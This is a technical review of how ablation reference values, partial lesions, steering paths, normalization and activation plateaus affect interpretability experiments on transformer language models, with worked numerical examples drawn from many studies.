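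| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the straight line was 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as the curve. Some of the curve's advantage could come from leaving more of the original activation in place. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the entire activation on the straight line, but on the curve they replaced only its 64 main directions of variation and kept everything else from the original prompt.

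Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, compared the straight line and the curve on the same four tasks, using the instruction-tuned version of the model and confining both paths to 64 directions. The curve's advantage mostly disappeared. The straight line and the curve totaled 0.1014 and 0.1011 on weekdays, and 0.1116 and 0.1152 on months. The curve was slightly better on letters and slightly worse on ages.

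This isn't a clean refutation either, because neither path changed the model's output much. In the weekday task, a day of the week was the model's top answer at fewer than 5% of the points along either path, and the target day had a probability of only 0.05 at the end of the path. An intervention with little effect can score as natural because the output stays near where it began. *MANCE* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, avoids this problem by hypothesizing that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on the manifold should preserve other concepts better. Neither weekday comparison matches the size of the effect.

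Two other results from Wurgaft and colleagues are not affected by the difference in how much they overwrote. In one, they started from a straight path and adjusted the activations until the outputs followed the natural sequence. The path bent towards the fitted curve, scoring 0.77 for weekdays on a scale where 1 means lying exactly on the curve, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The adjustment did not use the curve's location, so this is better evidence that natural intermediate outputs come from curved paths.

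The other result is from a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Here the curve was fitted in the full 64-dimensional space of the network's image encoder. Points on straight paths were on average 2.22 away from the curve, compared with 0.20 for points on paths that followed it. Midway along a straight path, the car in the decoded picture was blurred or its position was unclear, and it then jumped to its destination.

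### Curvature and the size of the step

A straight path stays close to the surface if the surface is nearly flat over the distance the path covers. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of curvature using artificial data on spheres in a 512-dimensional space. They compared steering in a straight line with a method that bends the path to follow the data. The two performed similarly below a curvature of 2. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far off the surface, and stronger steering pushed them farther.

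The size of the sphere explains part of this result. Its radius was 10 divided by the curvature, so it shrank from 5 to 1.25 as the curvature rose from 2 to 8, and a step of fixed length became four times as large relative to the sphere. The ratio of step length to radius of curvature is therefore a better predictor of trouble. In a partial lesion the step length is limited because α stops at 0, while a steering vector has no such limit.

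In real models, the evidence for strong curvature is less direct. Raval and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate distances along the surface and found many that were much longer than the straight-line distances. But their method is designed to lengthen distances where the trained networks disagree, so the extra length can reflect uncertainty as well as curvature. Steering along the estimated surface also did not always work better than steering in a straight line. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering, but it was much worse at making the model rude.

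In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied steering strength in models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The models' preference for the target concept, measured in log-odds, rose roughly linearly and then flattened. Their ability to write coherent, relevant text was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues attribute this decline to activations drifting off the manifold, and curves derived from this idea fit their data well. However, they assumed the drift rather than measuring it, and other kinds of interference could produce a similar decline.

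### Blending adds features, scaling weakens them

Distance from a smooth surface may be the wrong measure if activations are built from separate features. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in activation space, and only a few are active on any input. If a three-dimensional space has eight features and two are active at a time, every natural state lies on one of 28 planes through the origin, one for each pair of features.

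Scaling a state towards zero keeps it on its plane, with the same two features active but weaker. Blending it with a state from another plane usually moves it into the empty space, with up to four features active at half strength. Restoring the vector's length would correct a wrong radius, but it would not return a blended state to a plane.

Suppose natural states usually have between 80 and 120 active features. Blending two unrelated states with 100 features each gives close to 200, far more than natural states usually have. Blending a state with the dataset mean gives an even less natural result, because the mean contains a small amount of every feature that occurs in the dataset. If this description is right, most blends should leave the natural region quickly, so it is surprising that interpolations can have plateaus, stretches over which the output barely changes.

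Scaling towards zero looks safer by this count, but only if the features naturally vary in strength. A feature for how positive a review is may well appear at half strength in a lukewarm review, but a feature that marks whether a quotation is open may have only two natural levels, in which case half the usual level would be as unnatural as an extra feature. Real activations also have the large shared component seen in Gemma 3, and scaling the whole vector shrinks that too.

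Blending is much less disruptive when the two inputs are similar. If two prompts from the same template each have 100 active features and share 90 of them, the blend has 110 active features. The 90 shared features stay near their usual strength if they were similarly strong in both prompts, and only the 20 that were active in just one prompt drop to half strength.

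## Graded scaling compared with zero, mean and resampling ablation

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), which zeroes each of a small transformer's 16 attention heads at three stages of training, cautions that zeroing gives later layers unnatural inputs. It suggests that mean replacement or rescaling would give more faithful estimates of the heads' effects. Mean replacement changes what the experiment tests, but rescaling changes it much less, because zero ablation is the end point of scaling a head down. A half-strength head has lost the same kinds of content as a missing one, only less of each.

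Every state on an ablation path except the intact one depends on the reference value. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 for each unit that neuron P or neuron Q outputs. On the current prompt, P outputs 6 and Q outputs 3, and their dataset means are 5.5 and 1. Scaling each neuron halfway to zero lowers the logit difference by 3 for P and 1.5 for Q, so P looks more important. Blending each halfway to its mean lowers it by 0.25 for P and 1 for Q, which makes Q look more important. At α = 0.99, only 1% of the way to the reference value, all four drops are a fiftieth as large, but the rankings are still opposite.

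Making the lesion smaller therefore doesn't settle the disagreement. Michel and colleagues rank heads by the slope at the intact end of the path to zero, so their ranking depends on zero as a reference value even though computing the slope never sets a head to zero.

### What half strength leaves behind

It helps to split an activation into its mean over a dataset and its deviation from that mean on the current input. The mean is the same for every input, so only the deviation carries information about this one. If a resampled value comes from the same dataset, the three paths compare as follows at α = 0.5:

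| Reference value | Removed | Kept | Foreign content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Half of the mean and half of the deviation | The other half of each | None |
| Mean | Half of the deviation | All of the mean and half of the deviation | None from any single input |
| Another input's activation | Half of the deviation | All of the mean and half of the deviation | Half of the other input's deviation |

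Scaling towards zero adds nothing from other inputs, but it is the only one of these methods that removes the part of the activation that is constant across inputs. Miller and colleagues show why this matters with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position it outputs the proportion of the characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses its connection to the input only for information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information and makes the connection look unnecessary, whereas zeroing destroys it and makes the connection look essential. The same difference appears in partial lesions, where blending with another input preserves all the positional information at every α, but scaling towards zero to α = 0.5 halves it.

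Neither result is a mistake. Miller and colleagues ran three automated methods for finding circuits (the sets of components and connections that perform a task) on two such compiled models. When they defined the correct connections using the same ablation as the search, all three methods recovered them perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. For the sentences about Mary and John, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should explain only how the model picks the right name.

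### Putting every replacement on one scale

Ahmad and colleagues place all replacement values on a common scale, using pairs of prompts that call for opposite answers. Let m be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the clean prompt and on its partner, and let Δ be the partner's activation minus the clean one. A clamp, which fixes the neuron's activation at a value v, then has the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

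A dose of +1 gives the clean value, −1 gives the partner's value, and 0 gives their midpoint, which favours neither answer.

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. With the true statement as the clean prompt, m is 2, Δ is −2 and the formula simplifies to λ = v − 2. Scaling the neuron to two thirds gives an activation of 2 and a dose of 0, which already removes the whole true/false signal. Scaling it to one third gives an activation of 1 and a dose of −1, so the neuron outputs what it would on the false statement. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which goes beyond the full counterfactual.

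If the false statement is the clean prompt instead, the midpoint is still 2, but Δ is +2 and λ = 2 − v. The same zero clamp now has a dose of +2, so "removing" the neuron doubles the signal that the statement is false. The dose of zero ablation averages 0 over the two prompts, although it isn't neutral on either one.

Because the ablation path is a straight line, the dose anywhere on it follows from the dose of the reference value:

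dose at α = α + (1 − α) × dose of the reference value

For the neuron above, this gives:

| Clean value | Reference value | Dose at α = 0 | Dose at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 (zero ablation) | +2 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 2 (the mean) | 0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1 (from a false statement) | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 (from a true statement) | +1 | +1 |

Half strength can leave a weaker signal, no signal, a reversed one, a stronger one or an unchanged one.

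Scaling towards zero also lowers the neuron's output on both prompts. At half strength the neuron outputs 1.5 on the true statement and 0.5 on the false one, which halves the gap between them. But a later neuron that fires only when its input is above 2 would not fire on either statement. Halfway to the mean, the outputs are 2.5 and 1.5, so the later neuron still fires only on the true statement.

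### Where the standard ablations land

Ahmad and colleagues measured these doses in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, and those in each pair differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

Zero ablation is neutral for such a neuron only if the pair's midpoint is zero, and Ahmad and colleagues found that neurons specialized for the task rarely rest at zero.

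Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference dataset contains as many true statements as false ones. If a fraction q of the dataset has the same label as the clean prompt, the average dose is 2q − 1. When three quarters of the dataset has the same label, a "full" mean ablation has an average dose of +0.5 and leaves half of the signal in place.

On single pairs, the dose of mean ablation reached 5.1 in absolute value, because the formula divides by the contrast between the two prompts. Suppose the neuron outputs 2.24 on a true statement and 2.16 on its partner, and its mean over the dataset is 2. Mean ablation has a dose of −5, although it moves the activation by only 0.24. An extreme dose means that the change is large compared with the difference between these two prompts, not necessarily that it is large or unnatural in itself.

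When values are resampled from a balanced pool, about half come from statements with the same label. These have a dose near +1 and change almost nothing. The rest come from statements with the opposite label, and these have a dose near −1 and reverse the signal. If the doses were exactly +1 and −1 in equal numbers, their variance would be 1. The measured variances were between 1.35 and 2.48 because activations also vary among statements with the same label. If the values come from general text instead, the average dose depends on the neuron's average activation on that text. When that average is near zero, resampling is zero ablation plus noise.

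Ahmad and colleagues studied mean ablation of name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. The median dose was almost exactly 0 for both heads, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. Mean ablation can therefore control the dose much less well for one head than for another in the same layer.

The coordinate requires paired prompts, and Ahmad and colleagues leave open how it would apply to text generation, where a prompt has no obvious partner. It also assumes that the signal varies along one dimension. With three or more possible answers, one clamp can amount to different doses for different later components. Apart from the GPT-2 test, the evidence comes from one true/false task with the answer read at a single token.

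For vectors, the dose also leaves out whatever the activations on the two prompts share. Suppose a head outputs (3, 6) on the clean prompt and (1, 6) on its partner. Scaling the clean output to two thirds gives (2, 4), and replacing it with the midpoint gives (2, 6). Both have a dose of 0 along the contrast, but scaling has also removed a third of the shared second entry. Most of the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues avoid this problem because they clamp single neurons, whose activations are single numbers. Converting an activation to a dose also only changes its units and doesn't show how later components respond. Ahmad and colleagues address that separately by fitting straight lines to the responses.

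### An average activation or an average effect

Mean ablation and resampling can give different results even with the same dataset. Mean ablation runs the network once with the average activation, while resampling runs it with many activations and averages the effects. McGrath and colleagues, who emphasize this difference, regard resampling as probably the most principled choice because every value it inserts occurs naturally. In their experiments, however, the effect varied substantially from one inserted value to the next. They used values from 15 other prompts and averaged the results.

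The neuron in the earlier example has activations of 6, 5 and 1 on three prompts, with a mean of 4. If a later neuron computes y = ReLU(h − 4) from that neuron's activation h, then y is 2 on the first prompt. Mean ablation sets h to 4 and y to 0, so the later neuron appears to have switched off. Resampling equally from all three prompts gives a y of 2, 1 or 0, which averages 1, half the original output. If the later computation were linear, this average would equal the result of mean ablation.

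For these two methods, a partial lesion does narrow the disagreement:

| Scaling factor α | y, blending with the mean | Average y, blending with resampled values | y, scaling towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Near the intact end, the curves for the mean and for averaged resampling have the same slope, because the average step towards the sampled values equals the step towards their mean. For very mild lesions, the choice between the two therefore hardly matters, provided there are enough samples. The curve for zero has a different slope from the start. At α = 0.9, scaling towards zero has done three times as much damage as either of the other two, because the activation is three times as far from zero as from the mean.

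### Deleting information and spoofing it

Even a natural activation can mislead a model when used as a replacement, and Li and Janson call the resulting damage spoofing. Suppose a model has only two possible inputs, relies entirely on one component to tell them apart and always gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the component's information disappears, the model would ideally give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives its activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The second loss measures how strongly the model relies on a false signal, beyond the value of the missing information.

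Li and Janson call replacement with their least damaging constant, a*, optimal ablation:

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's predictions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two sets of predictions and is 0 when they are identical. The constant usually starts at the component's mean and is then improved by gradient descent.

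No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, a*. Such a replacement is a random draw from a set of constants, so its average damage is an average of the damage from those constants, none of which does less than a*. Because every constant deletes the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of a* to spoofing.

They compared the methods on 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. As a benchmark they used counterfactual ablation, which takes each activation from a copy of the same sentence with random, distinct names. This keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the sentence. The table converts their median ratios into multiples of the damage from optimal ablation:

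| Replacement | Damage for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | About 9 times | 0.590 |
| Mean | About 3 times | 0.825 |
| Resampled value | Nearly 6 times | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

The rank correlations matter more for finding important components. If zero ablation did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation for every component, the two methods would produce the same ranking. Zero ablation's much lower correlation means that it often puts different components near the top.

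Optimal ablation also made a known circuit compare better with alternatives. Wang and colleagues had found a 26-head circuit by hand. Li and Janson searched for better circuits that were no larger, judging each by the damage from ablating everything outside it. With mean, resampling or counterfactual ablation, they found circuits with 84% to 85% less damage than the original. With optimal ablation, the best alternative had only 29% less. Much of the original circuit's apparent weakness may therefore have come from misleading values that the other methods gave to the parts outside it.

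Li and Janson acknowledge that the method can leave some spoofing, since a component that normally conveys exact information may have no value that means "unknown". The chosen constant might also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks because dormant duplicate mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that a model can have some redundancy.

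A constant that is optimal for full ablation can also work poorly for partial lesions. Suppose a component outputs 3 on three prompts and 1 on a fourth, and later layers depend only on whether the value is above 2. Any constant puts at least one prompt on the wrong side of 2, so 5 and 2.5 are both optimal because each misplaces only the fourth. At half strength, moving toward 5 changes the fourth prompt's value from 1 to 3, which is still on the wrong side, while moving toward 2.5 changes it to 1.75, which is on the right side. Optimizing only the fully ablated state can't distinguish between these two constants.

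### How often the choice changes the answer

In some experiments, the choice of ablation method makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Mean ablation did about 90% as much damage as zero ablation on GSM8K and on a separate arithmetic test, and neither had much effect on general abilities. But this comparison starts from a fixed list of heads, so it doesn't show whether a search with mean ablation would have picked the same five. *Successor Heads* (2023), which studies heads that help a model continue ordered sequences such as the days of the week, reports that its results changed little with resampling instead of mean ablation.

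The distribution of activations helps explain when zero and mean ablation agree. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama's *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) examined the individual components of attention heads' outputs before the output matrix mixes them. Most had roughly symmetric distributions centred on zero, so zero and mean ablation would set them to nearly the same value. A minority did not, including one with two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of a two-peaked distribution can be a value that the network rarely produces.

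They also tested the most common value, or peak, as a reference. When they ablated a random half of these numbers in the language model Mistral 7B, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 51% with the peak, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. With resampled values, it fell to between 18% and 27%. These values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so they matched the current input much less closely than values from another sentence with the same template would. The order was different in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, where values from random tokens gave the lowest loss when 90% of the numbers were ablated.

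Differences in code can matter even more than the reference value. Huang compared zeroing a head correctly with zeroing a slice of the attention block's output, where the heads are already mixed. On a copying task, the head effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. When two studies disagree about which head matters, it is worth checking that both ablated the same thing before attributing the disagreement to the reference value.

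Other choices also affect the result, as Miller and colleagues found when they retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. In the original test, which used mean ablation outside the circuit, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. In the retest, resampling gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, and using more sentences to compute the mean raised the score. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

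*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* addresses this uncertainty by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. The same check can be done for a partial lesion by running the series of α values once towards zero and once towards the mean. For a single component, the two states at a given α differ only by 1 − α times its mean output, so any difference between the curves comes from removing this constant part of its output.

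## How later layers turn a smooth change into a curve or a jump

Equal steps in α change a component's activation by equal amounts, but the output rarely changes at an even rate. Each layer between the component and the logits normalizes its input, turns attention scores into weights, and passes values through nonlinear neurons. Any of these operations can make the response curve, and many slight curves in sequence can produce a jump.

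### Normalization

Suppose a component adds the vector αh to the residual stream, and everything else in the stream adds up to a vector c at right angles to h. Apart from a constant factor, normalization divides the stream by its length, which is √(|c|² + α²|h|²) by Pythagoras' theorem. The next layer therefore reads the component's contribution at the size

α|h| / √(|c|² + α²|h|²)

If h is twice as long as c, this size is 0.894 at full strength and 0.707 at half strength, so halving the component removes only about 21% of its signal. If h is a fifth as long as c, halving the component removes about 49%.

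| Scaling factor α | Signal left, component twice as long as the rest | Signal left, component a fifth as long as the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 93% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Shrinking a large component also shrinks the divisor, which cancels much of the reduction. The smaller divisor also enlarges the rest of the stream. In the first case, the normalized length of the rest rises from 0.447 to 0.707 when the component is at half strength, and to 1 when it is gone. The ratio of the component to the rest still falls exactly in proportion to α.

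A single attention head is usually small compared with the stream, so its own signal falls almost linearly. The growth of everything else can still matter, because everything else is large. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect for a head that has only the final normalization after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

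Here S is the divisor with the head intact, S′ is the divisor after the ablation, and the direct effect is what the head's own vector adds to the right token's logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for 30% of the self-repair of heads' direct effects. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, they examined the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Ablation shrank the divisor on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was resampled, 99% when it was replaced with its mean, and 100% when it was set to zero. They explain this by saying that the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens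 the total vector.

Normalization can even reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry stream supports the right answer, a head writes (0.5, 2) and everything else adds up to (3, 2). The head increases the first entry, but it lengthens the stream mostly by adding to the second, which is irrelevant to the answer. The normalized first entry therefore rises from 0.66 with the head intact to 0.73 at half strength and 0.83 without it. Rushing and Nanda found real cases of this kind, in which zeroing a head with a positive direct effect raised the right token's logit.

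A common shortcut is to treat the divisor as fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 texts. The shortcut's average error in estimating the heads' direct effects was 49% of the average effect. The relative error stays about the same for milder lesions, because the head's lost contribution and the growth of the rest both shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − α as α approaches 1.

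### Scaling the whole state

Scaling an entire state x, instead of one component, does not change the output of a normalizer that divides by the exact length, because αx/|αx| equals x/|x| for every α above zero. The next layer receives the same vector at α = 0.01 as at α = 1. A plot of its output against α would be flat until α = 0, where the division is undefined.

In practice, normalizers add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001 and a state whose entries have a variance of 1, the normalized vector keeps 95% of its length at α = 0.01 and 30% at α = 0.001. The constant turns the jump into a very steep slope, but the slope still reflects the normalizer and not the information in the state.

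This applies only to what the next layer reads. The stream itself is still scaled down, and later layers add their outputs at full strength. If the next layer writes a vector f, the stream becomes αx + f instead of x + f, so the original content makes up a smaller share of it. Very long states have the opposite problem, because a layer's output is small compared with them. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) had trouble with straight-line probes for this reason. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, they instead moved states around a circle, which keeps their length constant.

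### Softmax and thresholds

An attention head scores each position in the text, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two positions, the first one's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Suppose one earlier component supplies the whole gap, which is 8 at full strength. The weight is then 99.97% at α = 1, 98.2% at α = 0.5, 88.1% at α = 0.25 and 50% at α = 0. Halving the component changes the weight by less than 2 percentage points, and most of the change comes between α = 0.25 and α = 0.

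The curve also depends on how the component enters the score, which is the dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another. If the component supplies both vectors, the gap is proportional to α². At half strength, the gap is then 2 instead of 4, and the weight falls to 88.1%.

MLP neurons add thresholds. A single ReLU bends the response once, but two can make a step that is flat before and after the rise. The sum 5 × ReLU(h − 0.4) − 5 × ReLU(h − 0.6) is 0 while h is below 0.4, rises to 1 as h goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and stays at 1 above that. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth version of the ReLU, so their steps have rounded corners.

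A network can have a sharp step even if none of its layers does. Suppose each layer turns a value x between 0 and 1 into 3x² − 2x³, a gentle S-shaped curve with a slope of 1.5 at its middle. A value of 0.4 becomes 0.35 after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.002 after six, while 0.6 becomes 0.998 after six. The six layers together have a slope of 1.5⁶, or about 11, at the middle.

### Plateaus between two prompts

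Trained language models can have a similar response. The experiment that shows it interpolates between the states that two prompts produce. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran it as follows, with α converted so that 1 is the intact state:

1. Run the model on prompts A and B, and store the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of each.
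2. Blend the two stored states as (1 − α) × B's state + α × A's state.
3. Run the model on prompt A again, replace the state at that position with the blend, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Measure the distance between the resulting last-layer state and the one from the unaltered run on A, as a fraction of the distance at α = 0.
5. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α.

If the rest of the network were linear, the distance would grow evenly as α fell. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", it stayed small, jumped, and then levelled off. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions changed in much the same way. For two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost evenly. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the dissimilar prompts lie in different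 stable regions, where small changes to the state barely affect the output, and that the similar prompts probably share a region.

These examples used Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they draw finer distinctions.

Janiak and colleagues then tested two families of models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models. They also sharpened during training, and this levelled off earlier in a 1-billion-parameter model than in a 7-billion-parameter one. Before training, the curves were close to straight lines. An untrained transformer already contains normalization, softmax and MLP neurons, so the architecture alone does not produce plateaus.

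The two illustrative experiments use pairs that differ only in their last token, so both ends of the path are natural because the earlier tokens are the same. The large experiment uses unrelated pairs, so its α = 0 end combines B's last state with A's earlier tokens, a combination that no prompt produces.

The choice of measure can also create a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after a change to the state. The divergence curve looked like a step even when they changed the state after the last layer, where no later layer could have caused it. They therefore relied on distances between last-layer states, which usually showed a gentle early slope and not a completely flat stretch.

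### Natural and synthetic starting points

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had earlier asked whether plateaus surround natural states in particular. They took states that GPT-2 small produced on real text and random vectors drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, then rotated each in random directions. The model's predictions hardly changed for natural states until the rotation reached about 40°, but changed from the start for random vectors.

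Giglemiani and colleagues built more realistic substitutes from features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The simpler version replaced each active feature with another that occurs about equally often, and the more careful version also matched the angles between features. Natural states had flatter plateaus than either. The careful substitutes did about as well as random vectors, and the simpler ones did worse. A plateau therefore seems to require a particular combination of features, or some property that the autoencoder does not capture.

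Finlayson and colleagues compared pairs of states in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved along a circle through both states and measured how much the output of several layers changed per degree. Between two natural states, they found a barrier where the output changed quickly, and around each state a region where it changed more slowly. They also tested synthetic states, which either matched the natural mean and covariance or mixed coordinates from different natural states. Two synthetic states generally shared one region of slow change, with no barrier between them. When they picked one pair of each type at random, the natural pair had the higher barrier 94% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of synthetic state. Natural and synthetic pairs showed no significant difference in barrier height across a single layer, so the barrier builds up over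 several layers.

### MLP blocks and the sharpening of plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced this build-up in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model. They interpolated between two prompts and recorded the states after each later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper from layer to layer. Starting the interpolation later in the network made the plateaus less flat and the jump less sharp. When they kept the number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement fixed, plateaus formed at every depth, though early layers sharpened them more.

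To find out which part of a layer was responsible, they froze either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks. A frozen block writes the same output at every step of the interpolation, here its average over all the steps. Freezing attention hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLP blocks made the plateaus disappear. The MLP blocks were also most sensitive to small changes in their input where the output jumped.

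Variation in the MLP outputs is therefore necessary for the plateaus in these examples, but a few neurons with sharp thresholds need not be the cause. Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that changed sign between two prompts, although the output usually jumped only once. Many small bends at about the same place fit this result better than a single switch.

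Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without normalization, so normalization is not necessary for them. Baroni and colleagues had made this version by replacing the varying divisor with a constant, one normalization step at a time, and training briefly after each replacement. It predicted text almost as well as a model with the same extra training and normalization left in. Normalization might still contribute to the plateaus in the original model, since the MLP blocks could have taken over its role during the extra training.

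Other evidence suggests that normalization is not the main source of curvature. Baroni and colleagues used the slope at one end of a path to predict the effect of patching the whole residual stream, on 480 prompts from the task with Mary and John. The predictions were no more accurate in the model without normalization. Removing normalization did eliminate the 49% error for a head's direct effect on the logits, because normalization is the only nonlinear step on that route.

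### From whole states to single components

These experiments blend the whole residual stream at one token, usually near the start of the network. A partial lesion changes only one component's contribution to the stream, so it moves the state a much shorter distance. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues blended natural states that were about 40 units apart on average. The steepest change came when the second state made up between 30% and 70% of the blend, so a typical state had to move at least 12 units to reach it. Zeroing a component that writes a vector of length 5 moves the state by only 5 units. If the direction were typical, the state would stay on its plateau at every α, and the component would look unimportant even if it mattered in combination with others.

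The direction may not be typical, and some states start close to a jump. Scaling a head also usually changes its output at every position in the text, and later heads can gather these changes at one position. Plateaus in whole-state blends therefore do not predict whether or where a particular component's curve will jump.

The sharpening with depth carries over more directly. A component in an early layer has many MLP blocks after it that can sharpen its curve into a step. GPT-2 small's name movers are near the end of the network, and the curve that Gong and colleagues measured for them bends only mildly. Normalization alone doesn't explain the direction of the bend. If the heads' output were small and at right angles to the rest, normalization would put less than half of the total drop in the first half of the scaling, but Gong and colleagues measured 63%.

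### Error correction, boundaries and artefacts

Plateaus might exist because the network corrects small errors. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each active feature leaks a little into the others, and later layers need to suppress these leaks before they accumulate. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that a random change to a state is spread over thousands of inactive features, activating each one too weakly for later layers to respond.

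If this explanation is right, a push along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long push split between two features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models. They obtained likely feature directions from pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then fitted an exponent p, which is 2 if only the total length of the push matters and rises above 2 as the directions' thresholds become more independent. The exponent averaged 2.42 for the likely features in Gemma 2 9B and between 2.03 and 2.05 for the control directions.

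The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.42, a push split evenly between two equally sensitive features has to be about 6% longer than a push along one of them, compared with 41% longer if the thresholds were fully independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect directions dilute the effect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. They acknowledge that plateaus could reflect some other kind of learned robustness.

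A jump could instead mark a boundary between meanings. The almost straight curve between "mist" and "dust" fits this idea, and Finlayson and colleagues give more direct evidence. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found separate quiet regions for answers that comply with a request and for refusals. Moving the state at a single token into the refusal region made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. They also found separate regions for English, Chinese and Greek. On text from new sources, steering English towards the quietest point of the neighbouring region made a Chinese token the top prediction 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed steering strength. Such boundaries are compatible with error correction, since later layers could correct small errors within each region.

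Finally, the jump may be an artefact of passing through unnatural midpoints. The weekday jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues found only on straight paths fit this explanation. They found the same contrast when they assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk over it. Straight paths made the predictions jump from one end to the other, while paths along a fitted surface moved them through the grid positions in between.

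However, unnatural midpoints don't always cause jumps. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) blended the average states for two bell-shaped predictions, one centred on 300 and one on 700. On the straight path between them, the prediction centred on 500 was much too wide, while a path along the natural states kept the width about right. The absence of barriers between synthetic states is also evidence against the simplest artefact explanation, that any odd blend produces a jump.

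Evidence from synthetic states is inconclusive, because those states are unnatural in ways that a mean and covariance do not capture. Heimersheim and Mendel raised this doubt about their own comparison of natural and random starting points. They wrote that it may show only that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", in a way that happens to match the theory.

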